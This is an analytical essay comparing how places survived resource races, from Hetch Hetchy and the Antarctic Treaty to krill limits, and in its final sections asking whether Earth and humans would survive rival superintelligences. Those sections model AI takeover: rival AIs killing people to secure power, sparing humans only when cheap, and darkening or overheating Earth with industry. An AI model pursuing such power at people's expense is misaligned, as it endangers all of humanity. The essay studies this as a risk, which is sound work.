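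Dams provide several such tests. San Francisco wanted to flood Hetch Hetchy, a valley inside Yosemite National Park, to store water. Congress approved the dam in 1913 despite a long national campaign by the park's defenders. Sellars points to later cases in which conservationists won. They stopped a dam at Echo Park, in Dinosaur National Monument, in the 1950s and two more in or near the Grand Canyon in the 1960s. Runte replied that forbidding a project for a time is little evidence that the country will forgo it forever. That was a fair warning in 1983, but in 2026 the three dams remained unbuilt, more than half a century after they were stopped.

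The builders lost less in these defeats than it appears, because they had alternatives. The government flooded Glen Canyon, which was not in a park at the time. To replace the electricity that the Grand Canyon dams would have supplied, it bought a share of a coal-fired power station on the Navajo reservation, which burned coal from Navajo and Hopi land until 2019. Public sympathy saved the famous canyons, but people with fewer supporters lived with much of the damage from the alternatives.

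### Protected land around the world

Parks outside the United States show a similar pattern. In *High and Far*, Joppa and Pfaff (2009) examined 147 countries that each protected at least 100 square kilometres. They divided each country into squares one kilometre across and tested whether slope, elevation, distance from roads and cities, and suitability for farming predicted which squares the government protected. If governments had chosen land at random, none of these features would have predicted protection.

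| Protected land tends to be | Countries where this holds | Countries where the opposite holds |
|---|---|---|
| On steeper slopes | 107 | 25 |
| At higher elevations | 88 | 52 |
| Further from roads | 108 | 26 |
| Further from cities | 107 | 33 |
| Less suitable for farming | 76 | 56 |

The difference for farmland was small enough to be due to chance, but the other four differences were too large for that. Protected land also tended to lie in ecosystems with fewer species, so governments were not simply choosing the places with the most wildlife. In the median country, land with the features typical of protected land was three times as likely to be in a park as other land. The areas with the strictest rules were even higher and more remote than those with looser rules.

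Distance from roads is slightly suspect as evidence, since a park may be remote because its managers kept roads out. Slope and elevation are stronger evidence because making land a park doesn't change them.

Joppa and Pfaff conclude from this that if forests inside parks survive better than forests outside, some of the difference is due to the terrain, because loggers and farmers would have left many of those slopes alone anyway. American wildlife refuges are an exception. They tend to lie on lower, more fertile land because officials chose them for breeding birds. The study does not show that protection is useless on poor land. A law that has no effect today may matter when someone finds a use for the land, as it did in the Grand Canyon.

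### What protected each kind of remnant

Low value protected the driest and highest public land from homesteaders and helped tribes on poor reservations avoid allotment. This protection ended when someone found a reason to want the land. The Lakota lost the Black Hills within three years of Custer's report of gold, and the Blackfeet lost their mountains because of a rumour of copper.

The Osage kept their oil because they held a purchased title and used it to bargain before the richest fields were producing. The title helped them because they also had some political power. The Lakota had a treaty too, but by 1877 Congress could break it with few consequences. The Navajo relied more on outside sympathy. Reformers could embarrass an interior secretary in 1922, but they could not have stopped miners in 1875, when most voters in the West wanted the Black Hills open and the army was at war with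 the Lakota.

Public sympathy also saved the canyons from dams, but only after the defeat at Hetch Hetchy had helped create a movement large enough to influence Congress. Sympathy has protected scenery more reliably than people. The United States refused to dam the Grand Canyon but left uranium waste beside Navajo homes.

All these protections depended on a single government that could keep everyone else out. Settlers competed with one another for land, but Congress could end the race by closing land to homesteaders or mining companies, and no rival could ignore that decision and take the land first.

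## Whether a treaty or lack of profit protected Antarctica

Nobody has ever mined Antarctica, and the governments that claim parts of it have agreed not to press their claims. Antarctica is the best-known case of rivals agreeing to leave a place alone. But nobody has found minerals there that would be profitable to extract, so the governments may have given up nothing. The region's animals are a better test because catching them has been profitable.

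### The fur seals of the South Shetlands

In February 1819 William Smith, captain of a British merchant ship, sailed unusually far south to avoid bad weather off Cape Horn and sighted the South Shetland Islands, near the tip of the Antarctic Peninsula. Fur seals bred on the beaches in huge numbers, and their skins sold well in London and China. The first sealers arrived within a year. By the southern summer of 1820–21, dozens of British and American sealing ships were at the islands.

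James Weddell, a British captain who hunted there, calculated that crews took about 320,000 skins in 1821 and 1822. They killed every seal that came ashore, including mothers with pups a few days old, and he estimated that more than 100,000 pups died as a result. By the end of the second year hardly any seals remained.

Scarcity gave the seals little protection because they crowd onto beaches to breed, so a crew that found a beach could cheaply kill most of the seals there. Weddell thought a rule protecting mothers would have let sealers take 100,000 skins a year for many years. His figure was probably too high, since it is nearly a third of what two years of indiscriminate killing produced, but sealers could have sustained a smaller catch. No government had the authority to impose such a rule, and the next crew could kill any mother that a captain spared.

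Sealers returned in the 1870s and killed most of the seals that had come back. A small population survived at South Georgia, and its descendants recolonised the South Shetlands in the twentieth century. In 1972 governments signed a convention that protected fur seals and limited the catch of some other species. Commercial sealing has not resumed, but there was already little demand for it in 1972, so the convention may have made no difference.

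### Claims to land that nobody could use

Britain made the first formal claim to part of Antarctica in 1908, partly to license and tax whalers. By the 1940s France, New Zealand, Australia, Norway, Chile and Argentina had followed. Together the seven claimed about 85% of a continent that had no permanent inhabitants and almost nobody had visited. The British, Chilean and Argentine claims overlapped on the Antarctic Peninsula. In 1952 Argentine forces at Hope Bay fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party trying to land.

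The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims. According to Arctic Portal's *International Agreements*, both maintain a "basis of claim", meaning they reserve the right to make their own claims.

Few people expected Antarctica's land to be profitable soon. Peter Beck, a historian of Antarctic diplomacy, writes that the continent had an essentially "negative strategic utility". Governments had little wish to put weapons there, but they wanted to deny any advantage to a rival bloc, with the distant future in mind. Antarctica therefore had denial value, like the Sahara in 1890, and rivals claimed most of it for similar reasons.

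The rivalry intensified in 1957 and 1958 during the International Geophysical Year, an international research programme. Twelve governments ran stations in Antarctica. The Soviet Union set up several, and Americas Quarterly reports that by 1958 it seemed Moscow might soon act. If the United States responded with a claim, it would offend allies who claimed the same land, but if it did nothing, it risked falling behind the Soviet Union.

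President Eisenhower invited the other 11 governments to negotiate. According to TIME's *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice*, he aimed to freeze the political situation temporarily and to reach an agreement keeping any future war, hot or cold, off the continent.

### How the treaty removed the reward for claiming first

The 12 governments signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) in Washington that December, and it came into force in June 1961. Under Article IV, its most important provision, a government that signs does not give up its claim, weaken its grounds for making one or change its position on anyone else's, according to the text published by the United Nations. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2020) adds that nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one while the treaty is in force. Nothing a government does in Antarctica during that time can support or undermine a claim.

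Argentina and Britain could therefore each sign while believing that it owned the peninsula, and the Soviet Union could sign while believing that neither did. In Africa, rivals had settled similar disputes by dividing the land, which rewarded whoever had claimed the most beforehand. Article IV removed that reward. If everyone obeys it, a new claim secures no minerals and rivals can't gain title either, so even a claim as easy to make as France's to the Sahara would not be worthwhile.

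Some governments have not relied completely on the treaty. In late 1977 Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its base at Hope Bay, and in January 1978 she gave birth there to the first person known to have been born on the continent. Chile arranged a birth at its own base in 1984. Under Article IV, the births could not strengthen either country's territorial claim, but they might help if the treaty ever ended.

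The treaty also forbids military bases, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. Less than three months after signing it, France exploded its first nuclear bomb in the Sahara, where no rival power had a say.

Consultative parties, the governments with decision-making rights, can send observers to any station in Antarctica at any time to check compliance. American observers visited Soviet stations in 1964, when neither country would allow such visits at home. Inspection is fairly easy because a large military base or a mine would need ships, fuel and buildings, which are hard to hide in an empty landscape.

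### From a mining convention to a mining ban

The 1959 treaty did not mention mining. In 1973 oil prices rose sharply and scientists drilling in the Ross Sea found traces of gas, so governments began to worry about what would happen if someone found more. In 1977 they agreed informally to hold off on mining while they negotiated rules.

The Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities, adopted in Wellington in 1988, would have allowed mining under strict conditions. A commission would have had to agree by consensus before opening any area to exploration, and companies would have had to show that they could avoid serious environmental damage. The convention could take effect only if all seven claimant states ratified it.

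In 1989 Australia and France refused to join the Antarctic minerals convention. Environmental groups had campaigned against it, and two accidents that year strengthened their case. The Argentine ship *Bahía Paraíso* spilled fuel off the Antarctic Peninsula in January, and the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled far more oil in Alaska in March. Australia's treasurer, Paul Keating, also objected to the convention, partly because it did not guarantee Australia royalties from land it regarded as its own. Oil prices had roughly halved from their peak around 1980, so countries gave up very little by refusing to open Antarctica to drilling.

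In 1991 the governments instead adopted the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, known as the Madrid Protocol. Article 7 bans "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research". The Protocol came into force on 14 January 1998.

People often say that the mining ban expires in 2048, but it has no expiry date. As the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, an environmental group, explains in ASOC's *Introducing the Protocol*, parties will simply be able to request a review from that year. The rules for changing the ban are as follows:

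- The consultative parties can change it at any time if all of them agree. There are now 29.
- From 14 January 2048, any one of them can call a review conference. To adopt a change, the conference needs a majority of all parties to the Protocol, including three-quarters of the 26 governments that were consultative parties in 1991. That means at least 20 of the 26.
- The change takes effect only after three-quarters of the current consultative parties ratify it, including all 26 of the 1991 group. Any one of the 26 can therefore block it.
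- A change to the mining ban has to include a binding system for deciding whether to allow mining and on what conditions.
- If an adopted change has not taken effect after three years, any party can announce that it is leaving the Protocol, and its departure takes effect two years later.

The last rule weakens the veto. If a conference adopted a mining system in 2048 and Australia refused to ratify it, any party could give notice in 2051 and be free of the ban in 2053. But no government could bring this about alone, because it would first have to persuade at least 19 others from the 1991 group to support a mining system. A party that left would still be subject to the 1959 treaty, so it could mine but would gain no title to the land.

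A review date need not lead to a crisis. Since 1991, any consultative party has been able to call a conference to review the 1959 treaty, and none has, though nobody has yet had a strong commercial reason to.

### Whether Russia is looking for oil

The ban's exception for research is hard to police at sea. Survey ships fire compressed air into the water and record the echoes from layers of rock below the seabed. Geologists use the results to study how continents broke apart, and oil companies use the same kind of data to decide where to drill.

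In 2020 Rosgeo, Russia's state geological company, announced that one of its ships had surveyed the Riiser-Larsen Sea, off East Antarctica, to assess its oil and gas potential. The company estimated that the Antarctic areas it had studied might hold about 70 billion tonnes of hydrocarbons, equivalent to roughly 500 billion barrels of oil. Nobody has drilled there to find out how much the rocks contain or whether anyone could extract it at a profit.

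In 2024 the geographer Klaus Dodds told a British parliamentary committee that Russia might be prospecting in Antarctica. A Foreign Office minister replied that Russia had repeatedly assured the other parties that its work was scientific. The Protocol doesn't settle the matter because, unlike the failed 1988 convention, it doesn't define prospecting.

One way to tell scientific surveys from prospecting is to see who receives the data. The 1959 treaty requires governments to share their scientific results, whereas a company that had found oil would want to keep the details secret. Russian institutes have contributed many surveys to an international library of seismic data, which supports Russia's account. But published data can help a driller too, and Rosgeo's announcement stressed oil and gas. Inspectors, who could easily find a drilling rig, cannot check why a survey was done.

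### A resource that pays

Fishing needed a separate agreement because the 1959 treaty left every country's rights on the high seas unchanged. Governments were mainly worried about krill, small crustaceans that live in enormous swarms and feed the region's whales, seals and penguins. Soviet ships began experimental fishing in the 1961–62 season, and large fleets were working by the 1970s. *The governance of Antarctic krill* (2026) explains that the Antarctic Treaty parties responded by negotiating a convention, which took effect in April 1982.

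The convention created the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), whose members are 26 countries and the European Union. Nearly all the countries are also consultative parties to the Antarctic Treaty, so krill is a fairly direct comparison with minerals. The region and most of the governments are the same, but companies can sell krill at a profit as fish feed, pet food and dietary supplements.

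In 1991 CCAMLR set a catch limit of 1.5 million tonnes a year for the southwest Atlantic, where most krill is fished. It also set a lower threshold of 620,000 tonnes, which boats could not pass until the members had divided the catch among smaller areas. The members have since raised the upper limit to 5.61 million tonnes, but they have never agreed on the division, so 620,000 tonnes remains the limit in practice. *The fishery for Antarctic krill* (Trathan, Friedlaender and colleagues, 2025) points out that the 620,000-tonne figure has little scientific basis. Officials calculated it by adding up the largest catch ever taken in each part of the region.

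For more than 30 years, boats caught far less krill than the limit allowed, so it restrained nobody. Catches fell after the Soviet Union broke up, and in the early 2000s they were often close to 100,000 tonnes a year. They began to rise around 2010, largely because of Norwegian ships that pump krill aboard continuously without hauling in the net.

A second rule had more effect. In 2009 the members agreed that boats could take no more than 25% of the 620,000 tonnes from the waters off the Antarctic Peninsula, where whales and penguins feed. The rule had an end date, and in 2024 the members failed to renew it. American and Australian delegates later blamed a single member, which they did not name. CCAMLR's *Fishery Report 2025* (2026) records what happened after the rule expired.

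| Area | Yearly cap until 2024 (tonnes) | Catch in 2024 | Catch in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Peninsula | 155,000 | 164,641 | 359,266 |
| South Orkney Islands | 279,000 | 176,789 | 260,630 |
| South Georgia | 279,000 | 156,920 | 5,022 |
| Whole region | 620,000 | 498,350 | 624,918 |

The krill catch off the Antarctic Peninsula is the best evidence that an Antarctic rule restrained people who wanted to do something profitable. From 2013 to 2024, the catch was between 143,000 and 165,000 tonnes every year, close to the cap of 155,000. In the first season without the cap, it more than doubled. Some of the increase may have had other causes, since krill and sea ice move from year to year. China made this point in CCAMLR's record of the October 2025 meeting. But chance is unlikely to have kept the catch so close to the cap for 12 years.

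The fishing companies had promised to keep spreading out their catch voluntarily, but some members at the same meeting said they had not done so. The companies do appear to have kept an easier promise to stay out of waters around penguin colonies during the breeding season.

The overall limit on the krill catch held when boats finally reached it. Officials closed the fishery on 1 August 2025, four months early, and the catch exceeded the limit by less than 1%. Norwegian and Chinese ships, which had taken 89% of the catch, had to stop fishing while krill remained. The fishery closed early again on 12 August 2026, although The Fish Site's *Antarctic krill fishery closes for 2026* (2026) reports that boats had worked over a wider area that year.

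Whether the concentrated fishing does harm is still disputed. The Fish Site calculates that 620,000 tonnes is less than 1% of the region's estimated 63 million tonnes of krill. Matthew Savoca, a whale researcher quoted in *China and Norway push to increase krill harvests around Antarctica* (De Augustinis, 2026), replies that boats take the krill from two tiny parts of an area the size of Europe. CCAMLR's scientific committee advised in 2025 that the overall limit was not cautious enough by itself. China answered that the fishing had done no ecological damage. Trathan and colleagues say the dispute is hard to settle because whales are poorly monitored and the existing programme may be unable to separate the effects of fishing from those of a changing environment.

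### Deadlock at Hiroshima and Hobart

At their annual meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026, the consultative parties to the Antarctic Treaty again failed to agree on admitting new consultative parties, which requires the consent of all existing ones. Canada and Belarus had been waiting for years. At earlier meetings, Russia and China had held up Canada's application, while Ukraine and several Western governments had opposed Belarus, which supports Russia's war.

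The dispute has little to do with Antarctica, but it shows that conflicts elsewhere can stop the parties from making decisions about the continent. It does not directly threaten the mining ban, because the ban continues without any new decision. A newly admitted country also could not block a change adopted at a review conference after 2048, because only the 26 governments from 1991 have that power.

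CCAMLR's members met in Hobart, Australia, in October 2026 with two main proposals to consider. One was a marine reserve around the Antarctic Peninsula, which Chile and Argentina first proposed in 2017 and which China and Russia have blocked ever since. The other was Norway's 2025 request to nearly double the krill catch. The proposals had become linked. Matts Johansen, head of the Norwegian krill company Aker BioMarine, told De Augustinis that when other governments rejected the larger catch, China said it would not accept the reserve. Australia and others would not accept a larger catch without better monitoring and protection.

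After two weeks of talks, CCAMLR failed to agree on a new marine reserve, making this the tenth year in a row without one (Heath, 2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*). CCAMLR promised a network of reserves in 2009 but has created only two, one near the South Orkney Islands and a much larger one in the Ross Sea.

The members agreed to hold an extra meeting before their next annual session, according to Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026), which carries a statement from a group campaigning for the reserves. China also proposed a reserve. In *China’s Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name*, Walters (2026) connects the proposal with a Chinese attempt to rewrite the rules for reserves along lines that Russia favours, so it may not make agreement on the other reserves any easier.

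Because CCAMLR decides by consensus, any member can keep an existing rule in place or stop a new one. The limit of 620,000 tonnes survived in 2025 and 2026 because it has no end date, and Norway and China could not persuade every member to raise it. The cap off the peninsula lapsed because it had an end date and one member could prevent its renewal. The peninsula reserve does not exist because nobody created it before the fishery grew. Protection under such an agreement therefore depends heavily on what happens when the parties fail to agree. The mining ban is the most secure of these measures because it was in place before anyone could profit from mining and continues unless governments act to end it.

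None of these rules protects Antarctica from damage that begins elsewhere. In April 2026 the International Union for Conservation of Nature listed emperor penguins as endangered because the sea ice they breed on is melting. Most of the greenhouse gases responsible come from countries that have signed the Antarctic Treaty, which can comply fully with it and still warm the continent.

### Fish in the central Arctic and metals on the deep seabed

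The central Arctic Ocean has 2.8 million square kilometres of high seas. Thick ice used to cover it all year, but in recent summers up to 40% has been open water. In 2018 Canada, China, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Korea, the United States and the European Union signed an agreement not to fish there commercially until scientists know more about the stocks and governments have rules for managing them. The agreement came into force in 2021 and runs until 2037, then renews every five years unless a party objects.

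Nobody was fishing there, so no government had to send its boats home. Several of the same governments had already seen a fishery collapse before they agreed on how to manage it. In the 1980s, fleets from Japan, South Korea, Poland, China and the Soviet Union fished heavily for pollock in the high seas of the central Bering Sea. They caught well over a million tonnes in 1989, but by 1992 the catch had collapsed. The governments suspended fishing in 1993 and signed an agreement to manage the stock in 1994, but the stock still hasn't recovered enough for fishing to reopen.

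The comparison with the Arctic fishing ban suggests that governments agree more easily before a resource is profitable, but not that their agreements last. The Arctic ban has never stopped anyone from making money, and after 2037 a single government that expected to profit could end it. In that respect it is weaker than the Antarctic mining ban, which no government can end alone.

Deep-sea mining shows how an early agreement can come under strain. In parts of the Pacific, potato-sized lumps of rock on the seabed contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals beneath the high seas the common heritage of mankind, and the International Seabed Authority has regulated them since 1994. Like the failed Antarctic minerals convention, this system is meant to allow mining under shared rules. The Authority has issued about 30 exploration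 contracts, but it missed a 2023 deadline to finish its rules on commercial mining, and its members were still arguing about them in 2026. About 40 governments want a ban or a pause.

The United States never ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 US law, and days later The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine in the Pacific. In January 2026 the US government let companies apply for exploration and mining rights in a single step. The Metals Company has aimed to start production in late 2027, so commercial seabed mining had not begun by late 2026. If mining proves profitable, it will show whether an agreement can restrain a powerful country that never joined it. The Antarctic Treaty has not faced that problem, because every country with a large Antarctic programme belongs to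 it.

### Weighing the explanations

At least five things may have protected Antarctica: its minerals are worth little, extraction would cost a great deal, inspection is easy, few governments had to agree, and they agreed early. A simple condition shows how these fit together. Let G be what a government would gain by breaking an agreement, p the chance that others would find out, and L what it would lose if they did. It has a reason to break the agreement when

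G > pL.

Suppose a mine would earn a government 10, others would certainly notice it, and their response would cost the government 50. The agreement should hold, but it probably won't if the mine would earn 60. If others have only a one-in-ten chance of noticing, the expected loss falls to 5, so even a gain of 6 is enough to break the agreement. Low value and high extraction costs keep the gain (G) down, while easy inspection raises the chance of detection (p). Having few parties may raise the loss from their response (L), since a small group can organise more easily. Early agreement instead settles the rules before any company has a profit to defend.

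If G is zero or less, nobody would take the resource even without a ban, and that has probably been true of Antarctic minerals so far. Ice about two kilometres thick covers nearly all the land, and the surrounding seas are stormy and full of icebergs. Nobody mined the continent between Britain's first claim in 1908 and the informal pause of 1977, although no agreement prohibited it. Low value and high costs are enough to explain why there are no mines, and the ban has not yet been needed to prevent one.

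There is better evidence that the treaty helped keep the peace. In 1982 Britain and Argentina fought a war in the Falkland Islands and South Georgia, just north of the treaty area. They also had overlapping claims on the Antarctic Peninsula, where they had come close to fighting in 1952. But in 1982 neither attacked the other's stations in the treaty area, and both remained in the treaty. This was not a severe test, because the peninsula had little military value, but the two countries fought on South Georgia even though it was not worth much either.

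The krill fishery shows that the same governments can also limit a profitable activity, at least where satellites and observers can follow a dozen ships. They stopped fishing when they reached the overall catch limit, but they let the limit for waters off the peninsula lapse when it was preventing a larger catch there. Krill is only moderately valuable, however, and the Chinese fleet's growth depends partly on state support, so the fishery cannot show what these governments would do about a resource worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

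Several future events would help to separate the explanations.

| Event | If low profit was the main protection | If the agreement was the main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds an Antarctic deposit that would clearly pay | Governments seek to end the ban or leave the Protocol | The ban continues, even though some governments would profit from ending it |
| Fish that are worth catching move into the central Arctic | A party ends the ban when it comes up for renewal | Boats stay out until the parties agree on limits |
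| Krill prices rise sharply | Members break or abandon the limit of 620,000 tonnes | Fleets still stop when they reach it |

Isolating the effect of inspection would require comparing breaches that are easy to see with equally profitable ones that are hard to see. Whaling provides a rough example, since Soviet fleets in Antarctic waters hid illegal catches until observers came aboard. The effects of early agreement and of having few parties are harder to separate, because the two have usually occurred together. The deep seabed is a partial exception. Governments agreed on its status long before mining was practical, but the International Seabed Authority has about 170 members, not including the United States.

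## Which conditions for survival would hold for Earth among rival superintelligences

Remnants have survived past races because taking them cost too much, no rival gained by shutting others out, the people living there could fight or were useful, rivals kept an agreement, or someone powerful wanted to preserve them. Whether any of these conditions would protect Earth depends on when the contest happens, because nearly every mine, factory and power station is on Earth today, even though the planet receives only a tiny part of the Sun's energy.

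### Earth's changing rank

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates how fast industry could grow once AI and robots did all the work. Its author, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. A shortage of workers limits growth today, because extra factories are useless without people to run them. He finds that physical output could double about every year if factories could also produce their own workers. Growth would be slower at first. He expects the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four years, and robot production now doubles about every three years, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*.

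Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that the solar energy available on Earth is about 3,000 times what the economy now captures. Solar power in space could supply about a billion times more than that. Industry would reach the first limit after nearly 12 doublings and the second after another 30. Rivals would probably move into space well before they had used all of Earth's sunlight, and nobody knows whether industry would double as quickly there as on Earth.

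Before that move, a rival that left Earth alone would give up almost everything it could use, but afterwards it would give up very little. Earth would therefore be most valuable at the start, whereas the Sahara and the Navajo reservation became valuable only later. A protection that works only after the move is no use unless people survive until then.

| What protected a remnant | Earlier case | Earth while it holds most industry | Earth after industry moves to space |
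|---|---|---|---|
| Taking it cost more than it yielded | Unfished high seas | No | Perhaps for its rock, but not for its sunlight |
| It stayed hard to reach | Southern Ocean whales before factory ships | No | No |
| No rival gained by denying it to others | Barren stretches of sea | No | Only if nobody there could build or help a rival |
| Occupants could resist or were useful | Ethiopia | To some extent | Probably not |
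| Rivals could check and enforce an agreement | The overall krill limit | Checking is easier than enforcing | Yes, if no rival is far ahead |
| Someone powerful wanted it kept | The Grand Canyon | Only if they want it very much | Even a slight wish might be enough |

### What restraint costs in a contest

Suppose two rivals have equal resources, and each will end up with a share of the solar system that matches its share of their combined resources. One of them gives up a fraction e of its resources to spare Earth. Its share falls from 1/2 to

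(1 − e)/(2 − e),

a loss of e/(2(2 − e)), or about e/4 when e is small. If it gives up only the sunlight that falls on Earth, e is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the loss is about 10⁻¹⁰. If half its resources are on Earth and it gives those up, its share falls from a half to a third, so it loses a third of what it would have had.

The result changes if the winner takes everything. Suppose the restrained rival's chance of winning is

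(1 − e)ᵐ/(1 + (1 − e)ᵐ),

where m measures how decisive an advantage in resources is. When m is 1, the chance of winning equals the share in the first version. When m is 10, a rival with twice the resources wins 99.9% of the time. The table assumes that industry doubles every year.

| What the restrained rival gives up | e | Chance of winning, m = 1 | Chance of winning, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
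| Earth's sunlight | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 50% | 50% |
| One month of growth | 5.6% | 48.6% | 36% |
| One year of growth | 50% | 33.3% | 0.1% |

In the first row, the chance falls by only about one in a billion even when m is 10. A month's delay, the kind Greenblatt thinks sparing people would involve, lowers the chance by 14 percentage points. An AI would accept that loss only if sparing people were worth more to it than 14% of the whole prize. So an AI's slight concern for humans could be enough for it to spare them late in the contest but far too weak early on.

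In the most extreme winner-take-all race, the richer rival always wins. If two rivals were exactly equal, even the smallest sacrifice would reduce a rival's chance of winning from a half to zero, but real rivals would hardly ever be so evenly matched. If a rival thinks the other's resources could be anywhere from 10% below its own to 10% above, giving up Earth's sunlight would change the winner about twice in a billion contests. The danger comes much more from delay and abandoned factories than from the lost sunlight.

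### Low value, distance and denial

The energy needed to dismantle Earth might protect its rock for a while. Lifting a planet's material against its own gravity takes roughly 3GM/(5R) joules per kilogram, where G is the gravitational constant, M the planet's mass and R its radius. This is about 38 million joules per kilogram for Earth and 5 million for Mercury, so builders who wanted raw material would do better to start with Mercury, the Moon and the asteroids. But dismantling the whole Earth would take only as much energy as the Sun gives off in a week. Present industry is far from being able to supply that much, but the owner of a finished Dyson swarm could do so easily. Earth would then lose this protection, just as blue whales were no longer protected by their speed once whalers had better equipment.

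Distance would not protect Earth, because rival AIs would start there. It protected whales and fish because hunters had to travel to reach them.

The value of denying Earth to rivals would also be highest at the start. If one superintelligence left Earth's factories alone, the others could use them to build more. Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. He expects a ban on robots to fail under the same pressure, because any country that allowed them would soon have a much larger industrial base than those that didn't.

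Even after industry had moved away, an AI would still have some reason to deny Earth to rivals, because people might build another superintelligence or let a rival use Earth as a base. Keeping rivals out of a place doesn't require destroying it. France held most of the Sahara for years without using it, and an AI might only monitor Earth's data centres and launch sites. Rivals might even leave Earth as a buffer between them, as Britain and Russia did with the Wakhan corridor, but humans could govern that buffer only if no AI could easily manipulate or overpower them.

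### Resistance and usefulness

At first the AIs would need people to run mines, power stations and chip factories, but this might not last long. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces one worker at $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. People would stay useful as long as robots were scarce, and each rival would be trying to make more robots.

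Humans might still be able to do damage. In the AXRP interview, Assadi says that insurgents often make a war expensive for a much stronger enemy even when they lose. Filan adds that the more valuable the AIs' property is, the more there is for humans to destroy, though the AIs might also be much better at guarding it. Humans could do the most damage while the AIs' factories were on Earth, which is also when rivals would most want the planet. By contrast, the Lakota's land became valuable just as they were losing the power to defend it.

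But leverage also gives an AI a reason to attack. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests that weaker AIs would probably kill a larger share of people, because they would find it harder to secure power without doing so. It also says that an AI might spare people to keep human allies during the transition. Ethiopia's rifles protected it because Italy could go home after its defeat at Adwa, but a rival AI that depended on factories on Earth could not withdraw.

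### Waste heat

Even if none of the superintelligences wanted Earth, their industry could make it uninhabitable by darkening or heating the whole planet. History is a weak guide to this risk, and physics is more useful, because the damage in the historical cases was local. Uranium waste poisoned parts of the Navajo reservation, and underground nuclear tests contaminated parts of the Sahara.

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate what this would do to an Earth-like planet. If fuel and nuclear power release Q watts of heat per square metre of the planet's surface, the temperature rises by

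ΔT = T₀[(1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1].

For Earth, T₀, the temperature without the extra heat, is about 288 kelvin (15°C). S, the strength of sunlight, is about 1,361 watts per square metre, and A, the fraction of sunlight the planet reflects, is about 0.3. The power of 1/4 appears because a surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature.

| Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Warming | Doublings from present energy use |
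|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (today) | 0.01°C | 0 |
| 2.4 | 0.7°C | 6 |
| 24 | 7°C | 9 |
| 240 | 55°C | 12 to 13 |

Balbi and Lingam find that if energy use grew by about 1% a year, an Earth-like planet could become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. At one doubling a year, waste heat would reach the third row in nine years, although the oceans would delay the warming. The model is simple and leaves out effects such as melting ice, but because growth is exponential, an error of a factor of two in the heat changes the date by only one doubling time.

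Solar panels on the ground add less heat because the land under them would have absorbed most of the light anyway. If panels reflect 10% of sunlight and the planet otherwise reflects 30%, the extra heat is about 22% of the power they capture. But panels take up land. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, Binder designs a solar panel for the fastest possible growth, a thin plastic film that machines would roll out and staple to the ground. He calculates that energy supply need not stop an economy using these panels from doubling within weeks. His figures imply about 40 watts per square metre at a sunny site. At that output, matching the world's present energy use would take an area about the size of Spain, and roughly eight more doublings would cover all the land on Earth.

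Rivals could avoid this by moving their industry into space early. They would have some reason to, since heat also harms computers, but machines can run on a planet far too hot for people.

### What a Dyson swarm would do to Earth

A swarm between Earth and the Sun would do harm long before it was complete. By the same heat balance, blocking 1% of Earth's sunlight would cool the planet by about 0.7°C, and blocking 10% would cool it by about 7.5°C, more than the usual estimate of cooling during the last ice age. If the swarm doubled every year, it would go from blocking 1% of the sunlight to nearly all of it in less than seven years. Some of the infrared heat from a finished swarm would reach Earth, but plants can't use infrared to grow.

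Solar collectors beyond Earth's orbit would not block Earth's sunlight. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) concluded that life on Earth could survive a complete sphere of solar cells only if the sphere lay outside Earth's orbit. Even then, Earth would warm and need temperature control. A partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun would warm Earth by less than 3°C and generate electricity equal to 4% of the Sun's output, more than 700 billion times humanity's present energy use. According to pv magazine, it would cover 22% of the full sphere. The silicon alone would weigh nearly twice as much as the Moon.

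This arrangement would put a builder in a race at a disadvantage. Sunlight weakens with the square of distance, so collectors there would need about 30 times the area to catch as much light as they would at Mercury's distance. A swarm would have to double in size almost five times to make up the difference. Silicon cells would work badly in the heat near Mercury's orbit, but builders could put mirrors there and send the light elsewhere.

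Leaving a gap in the collectors would sacrifice less, though the gap would have to be larger than Yudkowsky's figure for Earth's share of sunlight implies. From Earth, the Sun is a disc about half a degree wide, and light from every part of it has to get through. At Mercury's distance, that requires an opening about 850,000 kilometres across, or 0.0014% of the sphere, which is about 30,000 times his figure. In the contest between equal rivals, giving up this light would still reduce a rival's share by only about three millionths, and collectors further out could catch most of the light that missed Earth.

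The opening would also have to move. Collectors at Mercury's distance circle the Sun in 88 days, while Earth takes a year, so each collector would have to turn edge-on as it passed between Earth and the Sun. Someone would have to keep this going for as long as the swarm existed, and clear away broken collectors that could no longer turn. *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?* considers what would happen if a moderately kind AI left Earth alone but converted the rest of the solar system. One reply was that such an AI could probably redirect sunlight to Earth with little effort, which is plausible if the swarm has a single owner.

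Earth would be harder to protect among rivals because its climate depends on the total shade they cast. If each of ten rivals blocked 1% of Earth's sunlight, none would do much harm alone, but together they would bring on an ice age. Each could also leave the turning to the others. Greenhouse gases from many emitters threaten Antarctica's emperor penguins in the same way. An agreement to leave Earth unclaimed would therefore not be enough. The rivals would also need to limit their total shade and heat and decide how to divide that limit among themselves.

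### Whether AIs could keep an agreement

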